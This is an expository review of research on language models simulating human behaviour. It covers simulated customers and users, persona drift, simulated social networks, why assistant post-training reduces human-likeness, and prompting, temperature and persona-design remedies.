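A paid participant playing a customer usually finishes the task, but a real customer can lose interest. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent eventually paid in 793 of them. Chen gave a Claude model a real conversation up to some point and had it write the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

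The simulated messages were 0.40 steps too keen for parents who didn't go on to buy, but only 0.09 steps too keen for those who did. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of real messages but 13.5% of simulated ones, and they were considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent replied "Busy" where the simulated parent asked about the price. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had much the same bias.

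The errors were largest after a sales pitch, when the customer was considering a purchase in 75.2% of simulated replies, compared with 45.3% of real ones. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or curt. This cut the error for non-buyers to 0.10 steps, but the simulated buyers were now 0.19 steps too reluctant. The difference between the two groups barely changed, and Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

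That conclusion is too strong, because the simulator's input was only the conversation so far, which didn't show who would eventually pay. Suppose half of real customers say they are busy and later leave, while the other half ask about the price and later buy. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time. Its simulated customers would seem too keen compared with real customers who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought, which is what Chen found after changing the prompt. The average over both groups is a fairer test, and by that measure the new instruction reduced the error from +0.24 steps to −0.04. For this service at least, a simple prompt seems to have removed most of the excess enthusiasm.

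Newer simulators can also be too argumentative. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with it. The table shows how often the next message disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's position, leaving out users who didn't reply.

| Who wrote the next message | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
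|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed, because its reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. One real user argued that nothing falls into a black hole, and repeated the argument after the assistant agreed. Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong. This excess knowledge also makes simulated survey respondents too accurate.

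The problem matters for tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency of assistants to give in to users who disagree with them. Such a test needs a user who insists on something false. If the simulated user objects mainly when the assistant is wrong, an assistant that gives in will often be right to do so.

Showing Luna three real replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still disputed about as often after agreement as after disagreement. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. Its rate of pushback was then 12 points higher after disagreement than after agreement, close to the 10-point difference for real users in that sample. Luna also corrected the mistakes of the user it was playing less often (41.3% instead of 56.6%), but disputed the assistant's mistaken objections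 nearly as often as before (52.0% instead of 53.7%).

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled the pushback and the Claude results come from only 200 conversations. The contrast with the polite customers on τ-bench may come from the newer models, the different setting or both.

### Shoppers and travellers

A simulated person may also have to act, for example by clicking through a shop's website. In 2025 Lu and colleagues used records of 31,865 real shopping sessions to test whether models could predict a shopper's next action from the earlier ones. Prompted models such as DeepSeek-R1 got the exact action right about 12% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on real sessions, reached about 17%. Both figures are probably well above chance, since a shop page can have dozens of things to click on, but neither model could reproduce a real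 person's visit.

In *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a commuting experiment in which 15 people chose between an expressway and a local road over 160 rounds. The expressway was faster when empty but became congested easily. GPT-4o, prompted with a traveller's past choices and travel times, correctly predicted 54.9% of the choices in the last 80 rounds.

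The researchers then had GPT-4o learn a written persona for each traveller. It predicted the person's recent choices, criticised the persona wherever the prediction was wrong, drafted several revised personas and kept the one that predicted best. A typical persona was an instruction to prefer the expressway unless it had been slow for five trips in a row. With these personas, accuracy rose to 65.5%.

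That is a smaller achievement than it seems, because the travellers' route shares show that a simple rule with no language model would have been right about 62% of the time. The rule predicts that each person will always take the road they took more often in the first 80 rounds. The prompted model did worse than this rule, and the learned personas did only about three points better than the rule. The comparison with people shows that plain prompting failed, but a sample of 15 is too small to establish how much the personas help.

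Other versions of the simulation, which followed standard theories of how travellers learn, predicted only about 41% of choices. Their simulated travellers switched roads too readily after a slow trip, while many real travellers stuck with a habit, including one who took the local road in almost every round.

Predicting one action at a time from a real person's history is also easier than simulating a whole sequence. If a model is right 90% of the time at each step and the errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When the model simulates the whole sequence, a wrong click also changes which page the simulated shopper sees next.

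### Slipping out of character

In long conversations, a model playing a person may gradually stop following the persona description and return to its usual manner as an assistant. Researchers call this *persona drift*. One suggested cause is that the description comes at the start of the text, so it has less influence on the next words as the conversation gets longer.

A model can also drop its role abruptly. In one of Naous and colleagues' tests, a simulated user asked an assistant a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A real user who needed help wouldn't know the answer either. As the user, GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, and UserLM-8b about 6%.

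Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested when to remind a model of its persona and what to include in the reminder. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages. After every four messages, the same models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

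Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the student model received a two-sentence reminder or the full persona again, either at three fixed points or whenever its score had moved too far from the first rating. A further version used the ratings to write a new instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
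|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, most of the symptoms had disappeared by the end. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders, since the scores usually crossed the threshold four or five times.

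The specific corrections worked best, but the figure of 87% overstates their effect. It covers only the period after the second of seven ratings, when reminders could begin to take effect, and the score still fell by 29% over the whole conversation. The instructions also named the behaviours that the judges would rate in the next messages, which in effect coached the model for the test. No real students took part, and a teenager with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms as a chat moves on to other subjects. If so, holding the score constant would be a mistake.

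### Simulated social networks

Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, built a Twitter-like network of 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini. At each step, a user saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five chosen to favour the opposing party. It could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After reposting, it could follow that post's author, whose posts might then appear in its feed.

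The personas came from the American National Election Studies. Apart from demographic facts, they gave each person's party and vote and listed whom the person loved and hated. The researchers measured political separation with the E-I index, where *E* is the number of links between the parties and *I* the number within them:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 if half of all links cross party lines. According to earlier research that Michailidis and Santos cite, 20% to 33% of links between partisans on real Twitter cross party lines, an index of −0.60 to −0.34. In the simulation with full personas, almost no links did, although the feed kept showing users posts from the other side.

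Michailidis and Santos argue that the model treats statements in the persona as instructions. The persona's wording makes this more likely. It described a survey participant who rated a politician above 90 out of 100 as someone who "loves" that politician, and the model acted on that word every time it chose whom to follow. Real people with strong opinions also follow colleagues, comedians and football clubs.

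Removing users' party, vote, and lists of loves and hates from their public profiles made little difference. Removing these details from the personas themselves significantly increased the number of links between users of different parties, and strongly partisan users gained fewer reposts from their partisanship. The personas still included whether each user was liberal or conservative.

This correction removes the party and the vote, which were true facts about the survey participants. Leaving them out may make the network more like Twitter without making any individual user more realistic. But leaving them in can ruin the experiments that researchers build such networks to run. For example, if researchers wanted to test whether showing people more posts from the other party would bring the parties together, users with full personas would stay divided almost regardless of what was in their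 feeds.

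## Why assistant training moves models away from human behaviour

A model's departures from human behaviour could come from its original training text or from the post-training that made it an assistant. Researchers can partly separate the two by comparing a base model with the post-trained model its developer built from it. Both learned from the same original text, so any difference between them must come from post-training.

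### Three possible causes

Writers and editors have tidied much of the text that models learn from. An encyclopaedia gives the correct melting point of aluminium and omits people's wrong guesses. A newspaper columnist's opinions are more consistent than most people's, because the job is to argue a coherent case. A model trained on such text might well know too much and express opinions that are too consistent to pass for a typical person, and write neater messages than a customer typing on a phone.

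Another possible cause is that outsiders write much of the text about some groups, as Wang and colleagues argued. That would explain why models caricature groups and exaggerate the differences between them, but not why they calculate expected values or say "please" and "thanks" so often.

Post-training could explain more of the departures. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, argue that it rewards replies that human raters consider helpful, proper or socially desirable, and that pooling many raters' judgements favours majority tastes. Rewarding pleasant replies could make simulated customers too agreeable, and rewarding correct solutions could make simulated gamblers too rational. Either kind of reward could also make simulated people less varied.

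These causes can work together. The pretraining text may contain a stereotype as one answer among many, and post-training may then lead the model to give that answer nearly every time. Comparing base and post-trained models measures only what post-training adds. Testing the effect of edited text directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one on edited text and one on raw conversation. Without such experiments, the evidence about edited text and outsiders' descriptions is indirect.

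### How rewards narrow a model's answers

In reward training, the model produces an answer *y*, receives a score r(y) and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, it would do best by giving the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

average reward − b × Σ p(y) × ln[p(y) / p_base(y)].

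The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's, and b sets the weight of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible solution:

p(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a researcher asks whether a persona would return a lost wallet, and the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Training gives "yes" a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0, and b, which scales the penalty for departing from the base model, is 0.5. "Yes" then gets a weight of 0.6 × e² = 4.43, while "no" keeps its 0.4. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 92% and 8%. This split has an average reward of 0.92 minus a penalty of 0.13, or 0.79, which is higher than the 0.74 from always answering "yes"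 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.26).

A weaker penalty narrows the answers much more. At b = 0.1, "no" would appear about three times in 100,000, so a pollster with 1,000 simulated respondents would probably never see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* treats the fact that no answer's probability falls to zero as protection against collapse, but that protection is of little use to the pollster. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the average reward itself pushes the model to narrow its answers. The penalty only works against this push, and developers have to tune it carefully.

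Rewards reduce variety most reliably when they favour an answer the model already tends to give. If the base model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.1, the same reward would raise it to 0.45 and make the answers more evenly divided. If "no" earned the reward in the original example, the 60–40 split between "yes" and "no" would become 17–83, which would reduce variety but also change the majority answer.

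We also can't work out from the formula how much reward training affects simulated people. Developers mostly reward a model for being a good assistant, not for answering believably when it plays, for example, a bus driver. How much this training changes the bus driver's answers depends on how far the assistant's habits carry over into that role, which only an experiment can show.

### Variety at each stage of training

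*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed a single assistant model, Tulu 3, through its post-training. Its developers built it from the base model Llama 3.1 70B in three stages and released a copy after each. The model first learned to imitate example replies (*supervised instruction tuning*), then learned from comparisons between better and worse replies, and finally from rewards for answers that software could check.

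Ziaei had each copy predict 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from personas of about 60 words. The table gives the ratio of simulated to human standard deviations (1 is ideal) and the share of predictions that exactly matched the real person's answer.

| Stage | Spread, all 12 countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
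| After imitation | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After comparisons | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After checkable rewards | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

Tulu 3 lost about half its variety when it learned to imitate example replies, before any reward training began, so the reward formula can't be the main explanation for the loss. Imitation may also reduce variety, since training examples typically show one good reply to each prompt rather than the range of replies people would give.

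The software always took each copy's most likely answer, so the lost variety was between personas, not between repeated runs. After post-training, the model more often gave the same answer for different personas. But the base model's variety was of limited use in predicting individuals' answers. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of the four copies.

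The loss was also much larger for countries outside the West, although the base model had shown no such difference. Ziaei suggests that the original training text may contain less about these countries, but didn't measure this. Another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had almost no gap between Western and non-Western countries, so post-training doesn't always create one. The test used only six questions, all in English.

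One of the six questions asks whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o answered 1 for every simulated respondent in every country. Real respondents in Kenya averaged 3.44, and their answers varied widely. Ziaei attributes the model's uniformity to training that favours socially desirable answers. But 1 was also the most common human answer worldwide, so a model that always chose the most likely answer could have done the same without that training. When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o to state the percentage of people who would give each answer, and then drew answers from those percentages, the answers did vary, so GPT-4o could describe disagreement that it didn't reproduce when it played people one at a time.

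### Predicting what each participant did

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained models on a far larger set of human behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry transcribes one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw and what they did. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

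The model reads the transcript up to each response, and the researchers record the probability it gave to the person's actual response. The score is the *negative log-likelihood*, −ln(p), and lower is better. If a model gives "seaplane" a 90% chance of being accepted and the person rejects it, the score is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. A model that gave rejection a 30% chance would score 1.20. To predict people well, a model must therefore give some probability to their mistakes.

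Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions given further training, and the base model matched human behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. The average difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores (*Cohen's d*) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but the difference was consistent.

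The base version of Qwen2.5-72B performed best overall, with an average score of 1.557, equivalent to giving each human response a probability of about 21%. This is better than it sounds, because the tasks range from choosing between two keys to naming any word that comes to mind, but much of what people did remained unpredicted.

The gap between base and instruction-trained models grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same period. All of these models come from one developer, and other companies' post-training may have changed differently.

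The gap appeared in every type of experiment but varied in size. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives the averages from the study's chart as 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language because they learned to predict human language. They also suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases on reasoning tasks, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

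Post-training changes which response some models give the highest probability, so excess certainty can't fully explain their worse scores. Excess certainty alone would worsen a model's score without changing how often its top choice is right. Suppose 60% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average score of 0.67, and one that gives it 92% has a worse score of 1.06, but A is the top choice of both, so both are right 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues compared accuracy on tasks with fixed options and found that post-trained models were less accurate than base models. This check doesn't show how much of the gap in scores comes from excess certainty alone.

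The format of the prompt doesn't explain the gap either. The main comparison used plain transcripts, which suit base models, but the instruction-following models did even worse when the researchers used the chat format those models were trained on. Adding facts about the participant made almost no difference to either kind of model. Post-training isn't necessarily harmful, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a later project to train models on the same kind of data, cites the result and starts from base models only.

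### Repeated games and single choices

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) identify conditions under which assistant training helps. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round. In another, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, whatever the product's quality. The others were a price negotiation and ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and another standard game.

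For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and history of the game and measured the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". They judged the better model to be the one whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. They then repeated the test with games played only once and with choices between lotteries.

| Human decisions | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by post-trained models |
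|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Ten-round standard games | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games but lost most of those involving single choices. Within the bargaining game, post-trained models likewise won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. By then a player may be punishing an insulting offer or returning a favour, which can't be inferred from the rules alone.

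Shapira and colleagues argue that assistant training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. In the games played once, people's choices correlated 0.62 with the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The average correlation between models' predictions and the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. A bias towards the equilibrium improved the predictions because people's choices were fairly close to it. Such games are also common in textbooks, so post-training may have strengthened something the models had already learned from idealised text.

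Changing the prompt didn't remove the base models' advantage in repeated games. Base models still won about five times as often, whether both models in a pair received the same plain text or both received the chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers tried ten versions of the prompt, some telling the model to be selfish or emotional or to predict what a human would do. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

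Fewer than half of the 480 possible comparisons, from 120 pairs and four types of repeated game, counted towards the numbers of wins. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model rarely produced a usable decision word or in which neither model predicted people well. Base models still won most comparisons when the researchers changed these thresholds. Among models with at least 14 billion weights, the base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.36 for bargaining but only 0.11 for the ten-round standard games. The human players were facing language models, usually without knowing it, and they might have treated other people differently.

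### Predicting how a group divides

Large post-trained models do better than base models on SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group, such as American workers on an online platform, and the model predicts what share of the group gave each answer. Of the 13,510 test cases, 7,167 cover a dataset's whole sample and 6,343 narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

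The best base model scored 15.90, while the top model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80. But post-training consistently helped only the larger models. In the table, a negative score means the model did worse than guessing uniformly, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
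| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |

Hu and colleagues found that the benefit of instruction tuning depended on how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers divide equally. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On questions that divided people more evenly, the base models did better.

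Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the two kinds of training. Training penalises a base model heavily for giving a low probability to something people often write, so the model learns to cover many possibilities. Reward training lets a model concentrate on one good answer. But a base model can do well on divided questions without knowing much about people, because a uniform guess is exactly right when opinion splits evenly, though it is badly wrong when everyone agrees. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2 overall, hardly better than a uniform guess.

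The researchers also estimated the two effects of instruction tuning separately. Making predictions less varied lowered the score by 1.74 points, while the training's other effects raised it by 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72. They think the gain probably comes from following instructions better. However, they asked only the post-trained models to state percentages, so the 6.46 points include any benefit from that method. The benefit must be considerable, since many post-trained models scored far below zero when Hu and colleagues used the models' token probabilities instead.

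The top five models all did worse than a uniform guess at predicting how funny people found jokes and how they answered a test of *Machiavellianism*, the willingness to manipulate others for personal gain. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to avoid objectionable views makes it worse at simulating people who hold them. This could explain the Machiavellianism result, but it's less obvious why it would affect predictions about most jokes.

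SimBench scores don't seem to be available for models released after early 2025. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result, from testing Claude Opus 4.6 on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The model's stated percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.142 from the real ones, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess. That would be a score of about 48 on SimBench's scale. But the questions differ from SimBench's and cover a much narrower range, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 40.80 on the full benchmark.

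### Why assistants win on one test and lose on another

Grief-Albert and colleagues also put these questions to three pairs of models in two ways, to test why studies of base and post-trained models disagree. In the first, the model played one person at a time in an interview and answered in its own words, and another model matched each reply to a survey option. In the second, the model estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real percentages, where lower is better.

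| Model | Playing individuals: base | Playing individuals: post-trained | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at playing individuals, and two of the three post-trained models were better at stating percentages. But the base models' errors when playing individuals were about the same as a uniform guess's (0.271), though they did clearly better than that guess on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

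The interviews also give some evidence about stereotyping. Base models shrank the differences between six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, to about 70% of their size in the real survey, while post-trained models made them roughly twice their real size. If outsiders' descriptions of groups in the pretraining text were enough to cause exaggeration, the base models should have exaggerated too, so post-training must have contributed, at least on these economic questions.

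Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss the possibility that a post-trained model is always playing an assistant, so a simulated Democrat is really an assistant's impression of a Democrat. Alternatively, post-training may only have made the model's output less varied. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the disagreement between SimBench and Psych-201 comes from the difference between describing people and playing them. SimBench requires a model to report facts about a group, which a large assistant may have learned. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Psych-201 requires a model to predict what one person will do next, given everything that person has done in the session so far.

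SimBench and Psych-201 also use different outputs from the model. A post-trained model might output an estimate that 60% of people would choose option A, even though its token probability for A is 92%. SimBench would score the 60%, which could be right, while Psych-201 would score the 92% and penalise the model heavily each time a participant chose something else.

How researchers read a model's answer can't fully explain the results, because Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities throughout and post-trained models still scored higher than base models on lotteries and games played once. But the target in those tests was the share of people who made each choice, as in SimBench, and the score was a correlation, which doesn't penalise predictions that are all too high by the same amount.

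Base models may be better than post-trained models at continuing the record of a particular person's behaviour, including mistakes and grudges. In the bargaining game, post-trained models predicted first-round decisions better and fell behind only when the prompt included earlier rounds. Most Psych-201 transcripts also contain a participant's earlier responses. Individual scoring doesn't fully explain the difference, because the first-round decisions were individual too. Neither study varied the amount of history while keeping everything else the same, so the effect of history remains a plausible inference.

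If a researcher only needs to know what percentage of a group would give each answer, the evidence favours asking a large assistant model for those percentages directly. A base model is the better starting point for simulating individual answers or repeated interactions. But the developers of the strongest models don't release the base versions, so outside researchers can't use them or check whether they differ from the assistants in the same ways. To simulate people with those models, researchers have to start with the assistant and try to make it behave less like an assistant.

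## Changing the prompt and designing better personas

Researchers who work with an already trained assistant model can still change its instructions, the form of its answers and the persona. These changes are easy to make and can all alter the results, but it is hard to tell whether a change has made the simulated people more like real ones or has only replaced one error with another.

### Telling the model to be more human

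Telling the model what it is getting wrong had little effect in tests by Bini and colleagues, where the simulated investors were too rational and the prompt asked for ordinary ones. Instructions about manner have a larger effect but can overcorrect. They removed most of the excess enthusiasm from Chen's simulated customers, but made those on τ-bench more uncertain than people are.

An instruction tells the model which way to change its answers but not by how much, so a researcher needs human answers to know when to stop adjusting it. Improving one measure can also worsen another. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate ideas for personal-care products from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. Instructions that nudged the models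 towards higher ratings brought the distribution slightly closer to the human one but made the ratings less useful for ranking the products.

Some researchers ask for a chain of thought, hoping that the model will consider the persona more carefully. This doesn't help with choices between gambles, which Liu and colleagues found it makes more rational, and it doesn't consistently help with political questions. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using 32 million simulated answers. They scored predictions of individuals' answers from 0 to 1, giving every answer option equal weight. On three surveys of American and German voters, having the model choose from a list of permitted options scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher than reading the answer from the probabilities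 of its first token. When the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing, the gain was slightly smaller, at 0.14 to 0.22. Reasoning did better only on a set of seven Pew questions about social change, where the gain was 0.05 with reasoning and 0.02 without.

Examples of human answers show the model how strong a response should be as well as its direction. In one of Maier and colleagues' methods, the model wrote a reaction to the product, then turned it into a rating in a separate step. The ratings still bunched together until the researchers added examples of the kind of statement that deserves each rating. But examples can teach a model what typical answers look like without teaching it why people give them. In Li and Ji's tests, such examples improved individual predictions but usually worsened estimates of a message's effect.

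### Why a higher temperature is a poor source of variety

Simulated people vary too little, and raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, so it seems a natural correction. At temperature T, the software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(option) = p(option)^(1/T) / Σ p(k)^(1/T)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 92% and "no" 8%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 77% and 23%. No temperature can make "no" the more likely answer. Raising the temperature also does little when the model is almost certain, since the same temperature raises a probability of 0.1% only to about 3%. Suchecki and Florès cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave the same answer nearly every time to several questions on which people disagree.

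Changing the temperature often makes little difference. Maier and colleagues found little difference between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, and Ahnert and colleagues found no clear pattern when they compared always taking the most likely token with using each model's normal temperature.

A more serious objection is that raising the temperature makes simulated people less predictable without giving them lasting opinions of their own. Imagine a simulated public in which half the people are Democrats, who say yes to a climate policy with a probability of 92%, and half are Republicans, who say yes with a probability of 8%. Their probabilities for a tax policy are the same. The correlation between answers on the two policies is then 0.71. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers it to 0.30, which may be much closer to the human figure. But the correlation between people's answers to the same question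 today and next week also falls from 0.71 to 0.30.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found this problem in a controlled comparison. In one of its human datasets, 622 Americans answered 14 questions on topics from climate to veterans' care, and most answered again ten days later. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B each person's demographics, party and ideology. The model's answers on unrelated topics were 1.7 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained about three times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers followed party lines even more closely, with correlations 4.6 times as strong as people's.

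Bang and colleagues then tried the usual remedies, including raising the temperature, telling the model that real people often hold mixed views, and giving it several kinds of invented life story. These weakened the excess correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. On Qwen, the simulated people's test-retest reliability was 33% to 59% of the human level. A researcher who interviewed them twice would see about twice as much change of opinion as there really was.

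To check that randomness was responsible, the researchers reduced it by making each persona's most likely answers even more likely. The simulated people became more consistent, and their opinions lined up with their party again. An index of how far the correlations were from the human ones rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on the same index.

### Asking for percentages

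A researcher can ask the model how likely a persona would be to give each possible answer, instead of having it pick one. For a simulated 58-year-old Republican, the model might give 15% to "not at all worried", 30% to "a little", 35% to "fairly" and 20% to "very". This targets the lost variety directly, because the model no longer has to reduce its uncertainty to a single reply.

Of the eight methods Ahnert and colleagues compared, this one consistently gave the best match to the distribution of answers within groups such as women or people from one state. This agrees with what Hu and colleagues found when they asked assistant models to describe whole groups.

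Choosing one option usually predicted the individual's own answer slightly better than giving percentages did. Percentages also don't solve the problem Bang and colleagues found. If software draws an answer from each persona's percentages separately for every question, the added variety won't last until the next interview. The method therefore suits researchers who want poll results, but not those who want to follow simulated people over time.

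### Semantic similarity rating

Models that answer on a numbered scale tend to stay near its middle. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study that applied psychologists' quality checks to simulated respondents, found that models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people and the midpoint 17 points more often. Maier and colleagues at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive developed semantic similarity rating, which avoids asking the model for a number.

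The model gets a persona and a product description and writes a free-text reply about how likely it is to buy the product, such as "I'd probably try it if it were a bit cheaper." A second model converts this reply into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers have already made embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, from a firm refusal to a firm intention to buy. Software compares the reply's embedding with each statement's using *cosine similarity*, which is higher the more closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

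The last step turns the five similarities into probabilities. If s(r) is the similarity to the statement for rating r, and s_min is the lowest of the five, then

p(r) = [s(r) − s_min] / Σ[s(k) − s_min].

Suppose the similarities for the sentence above are 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.53. Subtracting the lowest, 0.42, from each leaves 0, 0.06, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.11, which add up to 0.48. Dividing each by 0.48 gives probabilities of 0%, 12.5%, 27%, 37.5% and 23% for ratings 1 to 5, and an average rating of 3.7. The full formula can also add a small constant so that the rating with the lowest similarity doesn't get a probability of exactly zero. Maier and colleagues repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

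They tested the method on 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had said how likely they were to buy a proposed personal-care product. Each survey covered one product idea. For each survey, they scored the match between the simulated and human distributions as 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative percentages. They also checked whether the simulation ranked the 57 products as people had, using a measure they call *correlation attainment*.

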